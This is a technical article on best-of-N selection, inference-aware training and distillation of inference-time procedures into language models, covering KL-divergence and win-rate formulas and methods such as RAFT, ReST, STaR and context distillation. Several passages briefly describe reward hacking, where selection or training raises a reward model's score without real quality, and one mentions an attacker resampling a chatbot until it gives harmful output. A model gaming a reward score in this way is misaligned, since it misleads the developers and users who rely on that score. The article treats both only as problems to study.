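# Inference-aware training and the distillation of inference-time procedures into language models

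## Selecting answers when a model is used, and training it beforehand

A language model generates text by sampling: it assigns probabilities to the possible next pieces of text, the software draws one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. The same prompt can therefore yield a different answer every time. During inference, the stage when the model is in use, developers can take advantage of this variation by drawing several answers, scoring them, and returning the best. This improves quality but requires more computation on every request. Two lines of research move some of that work into training. *Distillation* trains a model to produce, in a single answer, what the procedure would have returned. *Inference-aware training* keeps the procedure and trains the model to give better results when it is used.

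### A chatbot that draws 16 answers

Suppose a chatbot receives the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue." The language model writes 16 answers independently. A second model scores each answer, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

The model that writes the answers is called the *policy*, which in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) means a rule for choosing actions. Here each action is an answer, so a policy $\pi$ is a probability distribution over answers for each prompt, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before the training in question, usually one that developers have already fine-tuned on example answers.

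The scorer is a *reward model*. Developers show people, or another AI system, pairs of answers, record which answer they prefer, and fit a network whose score $r(x,y)$ predicts those choices. Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that if we observe only comparisons, it is unclear whether a true numerical reward exists beyond the ranking. They assume one for their analysis, as does most of the literature. Below, $R(x,y)$ is the quality people actually care about and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score.

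The chatbot's routine is *best-of-N*, with $N = 16$. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, write it as a three-line algorithm: draw $y_1, \dots, y_N$ independently from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, score each with the reward model, and return the highest-scoring answer. Best-of-N doesn't change the model's weights. It works even in the setting of *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), where the user can sample from a model but cannot inspect its internals or see its probabilities.

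Laboratories have used the idea at much larger $N$. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. This result used computation equivalent to 256 independent samples, with a learned scoring model to choose among them. Performance kept improving past the point where majority voting levelled off. Anthropic did not offer this parallel sampling when it released the model.

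Besides learned reward models, scorers include unit tests for programming tasks and proof checkers for formal proofs. *Verifier* is the general term for anything that scores or checks candidates, and *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) uses it for both learned models and exact tests.

Best-of-N is one of several *inference-time procedures*. Majority voting returns the most common final answer, and tree search extends promising partial answers and drops the rest. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes all of these in one notation. A procedure $T$ turns one distribution over answers into another. If $\pi$ is the distribution of raw samples, $T(\pi)$ is the distribution of what the user sees. When $T$ is best-of-N, $T(\pi)$ gives high-scoring answers more probability than $\pi$ does, and the two are the same when $N = 1$. *InfAlign* also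 covers an attacker who resamples a chatbot until it produces something harmful, which from the developer's side amounts to worst-of-N.

A selection procedure can only return an answer that the policy drew. If $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives a brilliant explanation of why the sky is blue a probability of one in a thousand, 16 draws will include that explanation about 1.6% of the time. Researchers call the probability that the reference policy gives to good answers its *coverage*. Huang and colleagues prove that coverage and the reward model's error together limit the quality that any method of this kind can reach, however much computation it uses.

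### Measuring the improvement

For open-ended prompts the usual measure is the *win rate*: how often an answer from one policy beats an answer from another on the same prompt, with ties counting half,

$$W(\pi \succ \pi') = \Pr[\,r(x,y) > r(x,y')\,] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[\,r(x,y) = r(x,y')\,], \qquad y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \pi'.$$

Sriraman and Block defend this choice by arguing that reward models are trained on comparisons, so comparison is the task they can reasonably be expected to do well. In experiments, the judge that decides the wins is often a different model from the $r$ used in training, because the policy has already been optimized against $r$.

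An answer's *calibrated reward*, or reward quantile, is the fraction of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt that score lower. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores within a prompt, so replacing raw scores with calibrated ones doesn't change which answer it picks. The replacement can affect training, because most training objectives also depend on the size of the scores.

Where an answer is simply right or wrong, researchers report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, then

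$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k ,$$

so a model that solves a problem one time in ten has an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. The user benefits only if something can pick out the correct attempt. When the verifier is an exact test, best-of-N always does so, and its success rate equals pass@N, as Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, note.

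Using a learned model as the verifier also creates a risk of *reward hacking*, where the measured score rises but the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. This can happen during selection as well as training, because each extra candidate is another chance to draw an answer that the reward model overrates.

### The standard training objective

Long before anyone trained models with selection in mind, developers were using reward models to train policies directly. The method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), and its standard objective is

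$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big].$$

The outer average runs over prompts. The reward term is the average score of one answer drawn from the policy in training. The other term penalises drift from the reference policy, measured by the *KL divergence*, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the new policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the new policy favours answers that are unlikely under the reference policy. The positive number $\beta$ weights the penalty against the reward, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, from which training starts.

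Balashankar and colleagues argue that penalising drift preserves the abilities the model acquired before this stage. Dai and Du stress that the penalty also limits how far training can exploit an inaccurate verifier.

The objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. In words: start from the reference policy and multiply the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Dai and Du substitute this solution back into the objective and find that, for each prompt, it equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*})$ plus a term that does not depend on $\pi$. Maximising the objective therefore means pulling $\pi$ towards a fixed, reweighted copy of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. On this reading ordinary RLHF is already a close relative of distillation,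 and Dai and Du file both under "amortization": computation that developers pay for in training so that later requests cost less.

### Sixteen nearly identical answers

The reward term averages the scores of individual answers, which is the wrong quantity to optimize if the chatbot will draw 16 answers and keep the best one.

If model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem on a test, and model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, both earn an average reward of 0.5 for correctness. With 16 attempts per problem and an exact checker, A solves almost every problem, while B still solves only half. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, describe how standard training wastes effort when a system gets many attempts. It keeps pushing the chance of a correct answer from 50% to 90%, which makes almost no difference with 100 attempts. Under majority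 voting, a correct answer with probability 0.35 already tends to win if its strongest rival has 0.1, so further training pressure only widens the margin. Chow and colleagues conclude that a model given several tries at a maths problem may do better if training favours varied strategies over its single best attempt.

The standard objective can remove that variety through the exponential in $\pi^{*}$. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a hard geometry problem where 60% of the preferred solutions use synthetic geometry and 40% use coordinates. Under the usual statistical model of preferences, a 60:40 split corresponds to a score gap of $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. If the reference policy uses both methods equally often and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy reproduces the 60:40 split. With $\beta = 0.1$, it uses synthetic geometry about 98%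 of the time, so drawing 16 solutions will not help much if synthetic geometry fails on this problem.

Measurements on real models show similar narrowing, though not always from the same cause. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, drew 16 answers per prompt from successive training stages of Olmo 3 7B, an open model, across 15 tasks. They estimated how many meaningfully different answers each set contained. The base model, before any fine-tuning, averaged about 3.4. Fully trained versions averaged about 1.8, and 1.3 on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, although the wording of their answers still varied.

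In the versions built for step-by-step reasoning, most of the loss of diversity came before reinforcement learning, when developers fine-tuned the model on worked solutions from just two other models. That step removed 62% of the base model's diversity. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their diversity on average. So narrow training data can make a model's answers more alike, as can the process that the formula for $\pi^{*}$ describes.

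*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) points out that sameness is not always a loss, since a model that concentrates on the correct answer may be what one wants for arithmetic or factual recall. On GSM8K, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 56% for the base model to 93% for the reasoning version, while pass@16 stayed between 94% and 97% for every version, so the narrowing there left selection almost as effective. On IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, Karouzos and colleagues found that 83% of the narrowing remained when they counted only correct answers. This is more worrying for the chatbot, because there are many good explanations of why the sky is blue, and a reward model cannot pick the best of them if it receives 16 copies of one.

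### Two ways to train for the procedure

One remedy is to drop the selection step and make the model good enough to do without it. Another is to keep the step and bring it into the training objective. In their appendix on related work, Huang and colleagues list these as separate lines of research: distilling inference-time procedures into policies, and designing "inference-aware" training. In symbols,

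$$\text{distillation:}\quad \min_{\pi}\; D\big(\pi,\, T(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big), \qquad\qquad \text{inference-aware training:}\quad \max_{\pi}\; V\big(T(\pi)\big).$$

Distillation makes $\pi$ close to $T(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, as measured by a divergence $D$ between the two distributions, often the KL divergence. Inference-aware training chooses $\pi$ to maximise the value $V$ of $T(\pi)$. In the reinforcement-learning version of Chow and colleagues' method, $V$ is the average true reward $R$ of the answer the procedure returns. Balashankar and colleagues use the win rate of $T(\pi)$ over $T(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, so selection is applied to both models, and subtract the usual penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

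| | Distillation | Inference-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution that training adjusts | $\pi$ | $\pi$ |
| Distribution that the user sees | $\pi$ | $T(\pi)$ |
| Answers drawn per request, for best-of-N | 1 | $N$ |
| Selection step in use | gone | still there |
| Role of the procedure in training | supplies a fixed target, $T(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | acts on the policy as it changes |

"Distillation" also has an older and broader meaning in machine learning, which is training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Here the teacher is the same model with a selection step added. For the chatbot, the developers would run best-of-16 on many prompts in advance, train the model to imitate the selected answers, and then sample only one answer per prompt when users interact with it.

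The position of $T$ in the two formulas affects what each method can achieve. Distillation trains the policy toward a fixed target, so one round can at best match what best-of-N achieved with the old model. Dai and Du observe that going further means distilling again from the improved model. Inference-aware training has no fixed target, but it optimizes how well the model performs with the procedure running. Ousherovitch and Tewari fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, once in the standard way and once for 64 attempts. Compared with standard fine-tuning, training for 64 attempts raised pass@64 from 59.8% to 67.6% but lowered single-attempt accuracy from 15.8% to 13.5%. A developer who later switched off the selection step to save money would therefore have a less accurate model than standard fine-tuning produces.

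## How best-of-N selection changes the distribution of answers

Distillation trains a policy toward $T(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the distribution of answers the user sees. When $T$ is best-of-N, this distribution has an exact formula, which several distillation algorithms use. The formula also shows how far selection moves a model from its starting point and what the model gains.

### The exact formula

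Suppose the reward model gives every possible answer to a prompt a different score, or that a fixed rule breaks ties. For an answer $y$, let $p_{\le}(y)$ be the probability that a single draw from the reference policy scores no higher than $y$, and $p_{<}(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. Their difference is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, the probability of drawing $y$.

Best-of-N returns something no better than $y$ only if all $N$ draws are no better than $y$, which has probability $p_{\le}(y)^N$. It returns something strictly worse with probability $p_{<}(y)^N$. Subtracting gives the probability that it returns exactly $y$, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive:

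$$\pi_N(y) = p_{\le}(y)^N - p_{<}(y)^N .$$

Take a prompt with only three possible answers and let $N = 4$:

| Answer | Reference probability | $p_{\le}$ | $p_{\le}^4$ | Best-of-4 probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4096 | 0.347 |
| Best | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.590 |

The worst answer falls from half of all outputs to one in sixteen, because it appears only when all four draws produce it. The best answer becomes about three times as likely.

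Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, write the same distribution as a reweighting of the reference policy:

$$\pi_N(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\; p_{\le}(y)^{N-1}\,\big(1 + \rho + \rho^2 + \dots + \rho^{N-1}\big), \qquad \rho = p_{<}(y)/p_{\le}(y).$$

Their proof splits the event "best-of-N returns $y$" according to the position $i$ at which $y$ first appears. The $i-1$ earlier draws must be strictly worse than $y$, and the $N-i$ later draws must be no better. Adding the probabilities of the $N$ cases gives the formula. The factor $p_{\le}(y)^{N-1}$ shrinks exponentially with $N$ for every answer except the best one. The sum in the formula lies between 1 and $N$ and accounts for drawing the same answer more than once. For the middle answer in the table, the product of the three factors is $0.3 \times 0.512 \times 2.26 = 0.347$.

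Selection can therefore multiply an answer's probability by at most $N$, so 16 draws could raise the probability of the blue sky explanation from 0.1% to only about 1.6%.

### Win rate and KL divergence

A language model can word an explanation of the blue sky in an enormous number of ways, each with a tiny probability, so 16 draws will almost never contain an exact repeat. In the limit where no single answer has appreciable probability, $p_{<}$ and $p_{\le}$ merge into the calibrated reward $C(y)$, the sum becomes $N$, and

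$$\pi_N(y) = N\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,C(y)^{N-1}.$$

In this limit, the calibrated reward of a random reference answer is uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt or reward model. For example, a tenth of the answers have a calibrated reward below 0.1. The calculation therefore depends only on the quantile $u = C(y)$, not on the text of the answer. The density of $u$ is 1 under the reference policy and $N u^{N-1}$ under best-of-N.

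The win rate against the reference policy is the average quantile of the returned answer:

$$\int_0^1 u \cdot N u^{N-1}\,du = \frac{N}{N+1}.$$

Beirami and colleagues give an intuition for why best-of-N has $N$-to-1 odds of beating a single answer from the reference policy. If we draw $N+1$ answers from that policy and assign $N$ of them to best-of-N and the last to its opponent, each answer is equally likely to be the best.

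The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of the reweighting factor:

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du = \log N + (N-1)\left(-\frac{1}{N}\right) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

| $N$ | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 256 | 99.6% | 4.55 |

Most of the gain in win rate comes at small N, while the divergence keeps growing by nearly 0.7 nats with each doubling of N. Neither formula depends on the reward model. If the developers replaced it with a program that preferred longer answers, best-of-4 would still win 80% of comparisons judged by length. The win rate measures success at raising the score used for selection, and human judges may disagree with that score.

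### When the KL formula is only an upper bound

For several years, researchers treated $\log N - (N-1)/N$ as the exact KL divergence of best-of-N when plotting results. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound and the gap between it and the true divergence can be arbitrarily large.

Suppose a reference model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, and 1 has the higher reward. Best-of-N then returns 1 with probability $1 - 2^{-N}$. Its KL divergence from the reference model never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, which is the divergence of a policy that always outputs 1. The formula $\log N - (N-1)/N$ is therefore wrong for this model, since it gives 1.84 nats at $N=16$ and keeps rising with $N$. The win rate against the reference model also approaches 75%, while $N/(N+1)$ approaches 100%, because the reference model outputs 1 half of the time and ties count as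 half a win.

The effect is smaller in the three-answer example, where the true KL divergence at $N=4$ is 0.56 nats instead of 0.64 and the win rate is 77% instead of 80%.

Both formulas are more accurate when draws rarely repeat. If no answer has probability above $\delta$, Beirami and colleagues show that the KL formula is too high by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, and the win-rate formula by at most $(N-1)\delta/2$. The KL formula is therefore accurate when $N^2\delta$ is small. When $N$ times the probability of the top-scoring answer is large, its error grows roughly as the logarithm of that product. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) regard the KL formula as nearly exact for language models because each response is so improbable. That seems right for paragraph-length answers, but not for short factual ones.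 When Beirami and colleagues asked Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already loose at around 20 samples.

They also propose an estimate that needs only $\varepsilon$, the reference policy's probability for the answer that best-of-N returned:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N\!\left[\log N + (N-1)\log(1-\varepsilon) - \tfrac{N-1}{N}\right] + \big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^N\big)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^N}{\varepsilon}.$$

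When $N\varepsilon$ is tiny, this reduces to the old formula. When $N\varepsilon$ is large, it approaches $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, the divergence of a policy that always gives that one answer. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average is never below the true divergence. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases.

Older plots that used the formula overstated the KL divergence of best-of-N, so its real trade-off between win rate and KL divergence is at least as good as those plots showed.

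### The reward that best-of-N optimizes

Best-of-N involves no training and no explicit penalty for drift, yet it solves the standard RLHF objective exactly for a particular choice of reward. Compare the logarithm of the continuous formula with the logarithm of the optimal policy $\pi^*$:

$$\log \pi_N(y) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + (N-1)\log C(y) + \log N,$$

$$\log \pi^{*}(y) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z .$$

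The two coincide when

$$r(y) = \log C(y), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{N-1}.$$

The number of samples sets the strength of the KL penalty. Best-of-4 corresponds to $\beta = 1/3$ and best-of-16 to $\beta = 1/15$. A single sample corresponds to an infinite penalty, which leaves the reference policy unchanged. Sessa and colleagues derive the exact version for discrete answers, in which the reward is $\log p_{\le}(y)$ plus a correction of at most $\log N/(N-1)$. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) point out in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* that best-of-N is generally not the optimal policy for the reward model's raw score.

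Unlike a raw score, the logarithm of a quantile depends only on rank, as does the selection step itself. If one answer scores 10 points above all the others, the standard objective with $\beta = 1$ raises its odds against any of them by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Best-of-16 can make it at most 16 times as likely as before, whether it leads by 10 points or by a hundredth of a point. Amini and colleagues expect that using the log quantile will make training less sensitive to outliers, since reinforcement learning algorithms are known to be sensitive to the scale of rewards.

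The logarithm is also steep near zero and much flatter near one. Moving an answer from the 1st percentile to the 10th adds 2.3 to its reward, while moving it from the 90th to the 99th adds less than 0.1. Sessa and colleagues conclude that this reward mainly discourages bad answers and does much less to encourage excellent ones. The reweighting factor $N u^{N-1}$ shows the same asymmetry. At $N = 4$, an answer at the 10th percentile becomes 250 times less likely, while the best answer becomes only four times more likely. Answers below the 63rd percentile lose probability, and at $N = 16$ that threshold rises to the 83rd percentile.

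Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both properties make the log-quantile reward more robust to reward hacking than a raw score. But best-of-N can still choose an overrated answer, even though there is a cap on how much it can favour one, and Sriraman and Block find that it remains susceptible to reward hacking.

### In what sense best-of-N is nearly optimal

Best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.64 nats from the reference policy and wins 80% of comparisons with it. Many other policies have the same divergence, and Gui and colleagues asked what the highest possible win rate is at a given divergence.

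Since the win rate against the reference policy is the average calibrated reward, the question is again the standard objective, this time with $C(y)$ itself as the reward. The optimal policy is therefore

$$\pi_c(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,c\,C(y)},$$

where a larger $c$ allows more drift. In the continuous case, its win rate and KL divergence are

$$W_c = \frac{(c-1)e^c+1}{c(e^c-1)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}_c = c\,W_c - \log\frac{e^c-1}{c}.$$

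The optimal distribution matches the KL divergence of best-of-2 at $c \approx 2.29$, where its win rate is 67.6%, compared with 66.7% for best-of-2. At the divergence of best-of-4, the optimum has a win rate of about 80.4%, compared with 80.0%. Gui and colleagues report that the gap is largest at $N=2$ and shrinks as $N$ grows. A developer who wants the highest win rate for a given KL divergence would therefore gain almost nothing by choosing a different target from the best-of-N distribution.

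Best-of-N has a nearly optimal win rate for a given KL divergence from the reference model, but not for a given number of samples. Beirami and colleagues compare it with "rewind-and-repeat", which keeps drawing answers until one scores above a threshold. If a fraction $w$ of reference answers pass, rewind-and-repeat has a KL divergence of $\log(1/w)$ and a win rate of $1 - w/2$. At 0.64 nats, the divergence of best-of-4, it wins only about 74% of the time, less often than best-of-4. If one answer in four passes, it needs four draws on average, the same number as best-of-4, and wins more often, 87.5% of the time, but its divergence is 1.39 nats.

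How much this matters depends on whether KL divergence captures the changes developers want to avoid. Gui and colleagues have doubts, because answer length in their experiments varied widely in ways that the estimated divergence did not reflect. They see an advantage in best-of-N because it does not require estimating the divergence or optimizing against that estimate, whose errors an optimizer can exploit.

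Win rate is not always the right goal either, because it counts a narrow win the same as an overwhelming one. Gui and colleagues consider this inappropriate when rewards have a meaningful absolute scale. The evidence that best-of-N is close to optimal for average raw reward rests on stronger assumptions. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) study a model that draws each token (a word or piece of a word) independently, with a reward that adds up over tokens. They compare best-of-N with the policy that has the highest average reward within a KL budget of $\delta$ nats per token. For answers of $m$ tokens, they set $N = e^{m\delta}$, which keeps best-of-N within the same budget because its KL divergence is at most $\log N = m\delta$.

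They first show that, as answers get longer, the average reward per token under best-of-N approaches that of the optimal policy. They then show that any policy within the budget that nearly matches the optimal reward must also be close to the optimal policy in KL divergence. The KL divergence between best-of-N and the optimal policy, divided by $m$, therefore goes to zero. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, extend the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed stretch of preceding text.

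These theorems explain why best-of-N often rivals reinforcement learning in experiments, but they describe an extreme regime. A budget of 0.1 nats per token for a 100-token answer would need $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, samples. The theorems also allow the total divergence between best-of-N and the optimal policy to keep growing with answer length, as long as it grows more slowly than the length. Yang and colleagues found encouraging results in numerical tests of smaller cases. With random distributions over more than 1,000 possible outputs, the divergence stayed below 0.01 nats for every $N$ up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs it could be much larger, though still below 0.5 nats.

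Balasundaram and Rameshwar also show that, for continuous rewards, the match is exact if and only if the raw reward is already a log quantile, up to scale and a constant shift. There is no reason to expect ordinary reward models to produce scores of that form.

The choice of measure also matters when the verifier is imperfect. Sriraman and Block prove that, among methods that can only sample and score answers, best-of-N is optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor but suboptimal for expected reward.

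### Best-of-N applied to best-of-N

If the chatbot draws four groups of four answers, picks the best in each group, and then picks the best of the four winners, it has found the best of all 16. Best-of-4 applied to the best-of-4 distribution is therefore best-of-16 applied to the original policy. More generally, $M$ rounds of best-of-N amount to best-of-$N^M$, as Sessa and colleagues note.

Each round of best-of-$N$ raises the cumulative probabilities to the power $N$, so two rounds raise them to the power $N^2$. In the three-answer example, best-of-4 gives cumulative probabilities of 0.0625, 0.4096 and 1. Raising these to the fourth power again gives the best answer a probability of 97.2%, the same as best-of-16 applied to the original probabilities.

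A developer could in principle reach large values of $N$ by distilling best-of-2 repeatedly, starting each round from the model the last one produced. If each round were perfect, ten rounds would reproduce best-of-1,024 while drawing only two candidates at a time for selection. In practice, each round of distillation is only approximate, and its errors carry over into the next.

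## Fine-tuning on the outputs of an inference-time procedure

The simplest way to distil best-of-N is to fine-tune the model on saved outputs of the procedure, for one round or several, without using the formula for $\pi_N$. The same method applies to procedures that involve no selection, and it works much better for some than for others.

| What training removes | How developers collect data | Training pair | What the trained model writes |
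|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Draw several answers, keep the best or the correct ones | Prompt → kept answer | One answer |
| A long prompt | Put instructions or examples before the prompt | Prompt alone → the same answer | An answer in the instructed style |
| Critique and revision | Have the model draft, criticise and rewrite | Prompt → last rewrite | The revised kind of answer at once |
| Intermediate reasoning | Have the model reason, then answer | Prompt → answer alone | An answer without the reasoning |
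| A written policy | Have the model reason with the policy in its prompt | Prompt alone → reasoning and answer | Reasoning, then an answer |

### What fine-tuning minimises

For a given prompt, let $\tau(y)$ be the probability that the procedure returns answer $y$, so that $\tau = T(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Fine-tuning on the saved answers raises the average log-probability that the model gives them. The KL divergence between the target and the model is

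$$\mathrm{KL}(\tau \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\tau}[\log \tau(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\tau}[\log \pi(y)] .$$

The first term doesn't depend on the model, so raising the average log-probability lowers this divergence by the same amount. This is the *forward* KL divergence, which averages over the target's answers, whereas the *reverse* KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$, averages over the model's own. Estimating the forward divergence's gradient requires only samples from the procedure, not the probabilities of those samples, so the recipe works as easily for a tree search as for best-of-N.

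The two directions penalize different mistakes. Suppose that, when asked why the sky is blue, the procedure returns a story about bouncing light half the time and an experiment with milk in water the other half. A model that always tells the story has an infinite forward divergence, because it gives zero probability to the experiment, but its reverse divergence is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. Another model gives each good answer 40% of the time and gives poor answers that the procedure never returns the remaining 20% of the time. Its forward divergence is only 0.22 nats, but its reverse divergence is infinite.

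With unlimited data and capacity, the model would match the target under either measure. When data or capacity is limited, fine-tuning pushes the model to assign probability to everything the procedure returns, even if some probability also goes to answers the procedure would never return. Fine-tuning also copies the procedure's mistakes. In the earlier three-answer example, a model that matched best-of-4 exactly would still give the worst answer one time in sixteen.

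Another weakness of fine-tuning is exposure bias. The model learns to predict each token from the procedure's preceding tokens, but in use it continues from its own tokens. An early mistake can therefore lead it into text unlike anything in its training data.

### Keeping the best or the correct answers

Fine-tuning on the outputs of a selection procedure is usually called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) tried it on LLaMA-7B after fine-tuning the model on example conversations. In each round they took 2,048 prompts, drew 32 answers to each, and fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring ones. The reward typically levelled off after 10 to 12 rounds.

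Single answers from the final model had an average reward of 2.29, up from 0.77 at the start. Two runs of PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, reached 2.08 and 2.16. On 100 test prompts, human judges preferred the fine-tuned model to the first PPO run by 66 to 14 and to the second by 44 to 32, and the rest were ties.

However, best-of-32 applied to the *starting* model scored 3.43, so ten or more rounds of distillation recovered little more than half of the gain from a single selection step. If every round had been perfect, ten would have matched best-of-$32^{10}$. Keeping one answer per prompt gives little information about the whole target distribution. The distilled model also has to generalise to new prompts, whereas a selection step scores the actual candidates for each prompt. With eight draws instead of 32, the distilled model came closer to its target, scoring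 2.14 against the target's 2.48.

The wording of the answers did not become less varied, and one measure of vocabulary variety rose from 0.597 to 0.611. When Dong and colleagues drew the candidates at a lower temperature, which favours the likeliest tokens, the measure fell to 0.581. These results fit the forward KL account, in which the model copies the spread of its training answers.

Gulcehre and colleagues introduced Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) in 2023. Its Grow step generates a large dataset from the current policy, and several Improve steps then reuse that dataset, fine-tuning on the samples above a rising reward threshold. According to *Exploring Advanced Large Language Models with LLMsuite* (2024), ReST improved machine translation on two standard benchmarks in both automatic and human evaluations.

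*Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplifies ReST and interprets it as expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates two steps. The first step reweights the model's answers by how likely they are to earn a high reward, and the second fits the model to the reweighted answers. If both steps are exact, neither can reduce a lower bound on the log-probability of success. The method samples from a frozen copy of the model and updates that copy only between rounds, whereas standard reinforcement learning samples from the model as it changes.

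When the verifier is an exact test, developers can keep every correct answer. If the model succeeds with probability $p$, the target distribution is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)/p$ for correct answers and zero for the rest. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this filter to teach GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to reason before answering. The model wrote a rationale and an answer for each training question, and they kept the rationales that led to the right answer. They then fine-tuned the original model on those rationales and repeated the process with the fine-tuned model.

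They also relate the filter to reinforcement learning. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\mathbf{1}(y \text{ correct})\,\nabla \log \pi(y)\big].$$

If reinforcement learning gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong answers 0, with no baseline subtracted, wrong answers contribute nothing to the update. Discarding them and fine-tuning on the rest therefore initially moves the model in the same direction. The two methods differ when developers take many training steps on one batch, because the batch no longer represents what the updated model would write.

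The filter also discards every question that the model cannot yet solve. To get training data from those questions, Zelikman and colleagues put the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, asked the model for a rationale that reached it, and removed the hint from the training pair. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 36.6% with a few worked examples in the prompt. Training on rationales generated without hints raised accuracy to 68.8%, and adding those generated with hints raised it to 72.5%. Fine-tuning the model to answer directly gave 60.0%.

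STaR raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, only from 3.1% to 10.7%. The method needs a model that already succeeds more often than chance, and GPT-2 was too weak for it to work even on addition. On five-way multiple-choice questions, however, a guess is right about 20% of the time, and the filter then keeps any bad reasoning that preceded it.

### Moving instructions into the weights

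STaR uses a hint to generate training data, then leaves the hint out of that data. Context distillation does the same with a whole prompt. Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used a prompt of fourteen conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt improved their models' behaviour but took up space in the context window and required extra computation on every request.

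Fine-tuning on the fourteen conversations themselves would have taught something different. Given the numbers 1 to 63 in its prompt, a model expects 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list has learned that lists like it are common, but does not expect a new text to open with 64. Instead, Askell and colleagues trained the model $p_\theta$ to behave without the prompt $C$ as the original model $p_0$ behaved with it:

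$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big),$$

where $X$ is text from a large corpus. This is again the forward divergence, but here the training signal is the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities, which carries more information than a single sampled answer.

The distilled models produced about as little toxic text as the prompted ones. In head-to-head conversations, people preferred the model with the full prompt about 53% of the time, which the researchers regard as weak evidence of a small loss in quality from distillation.

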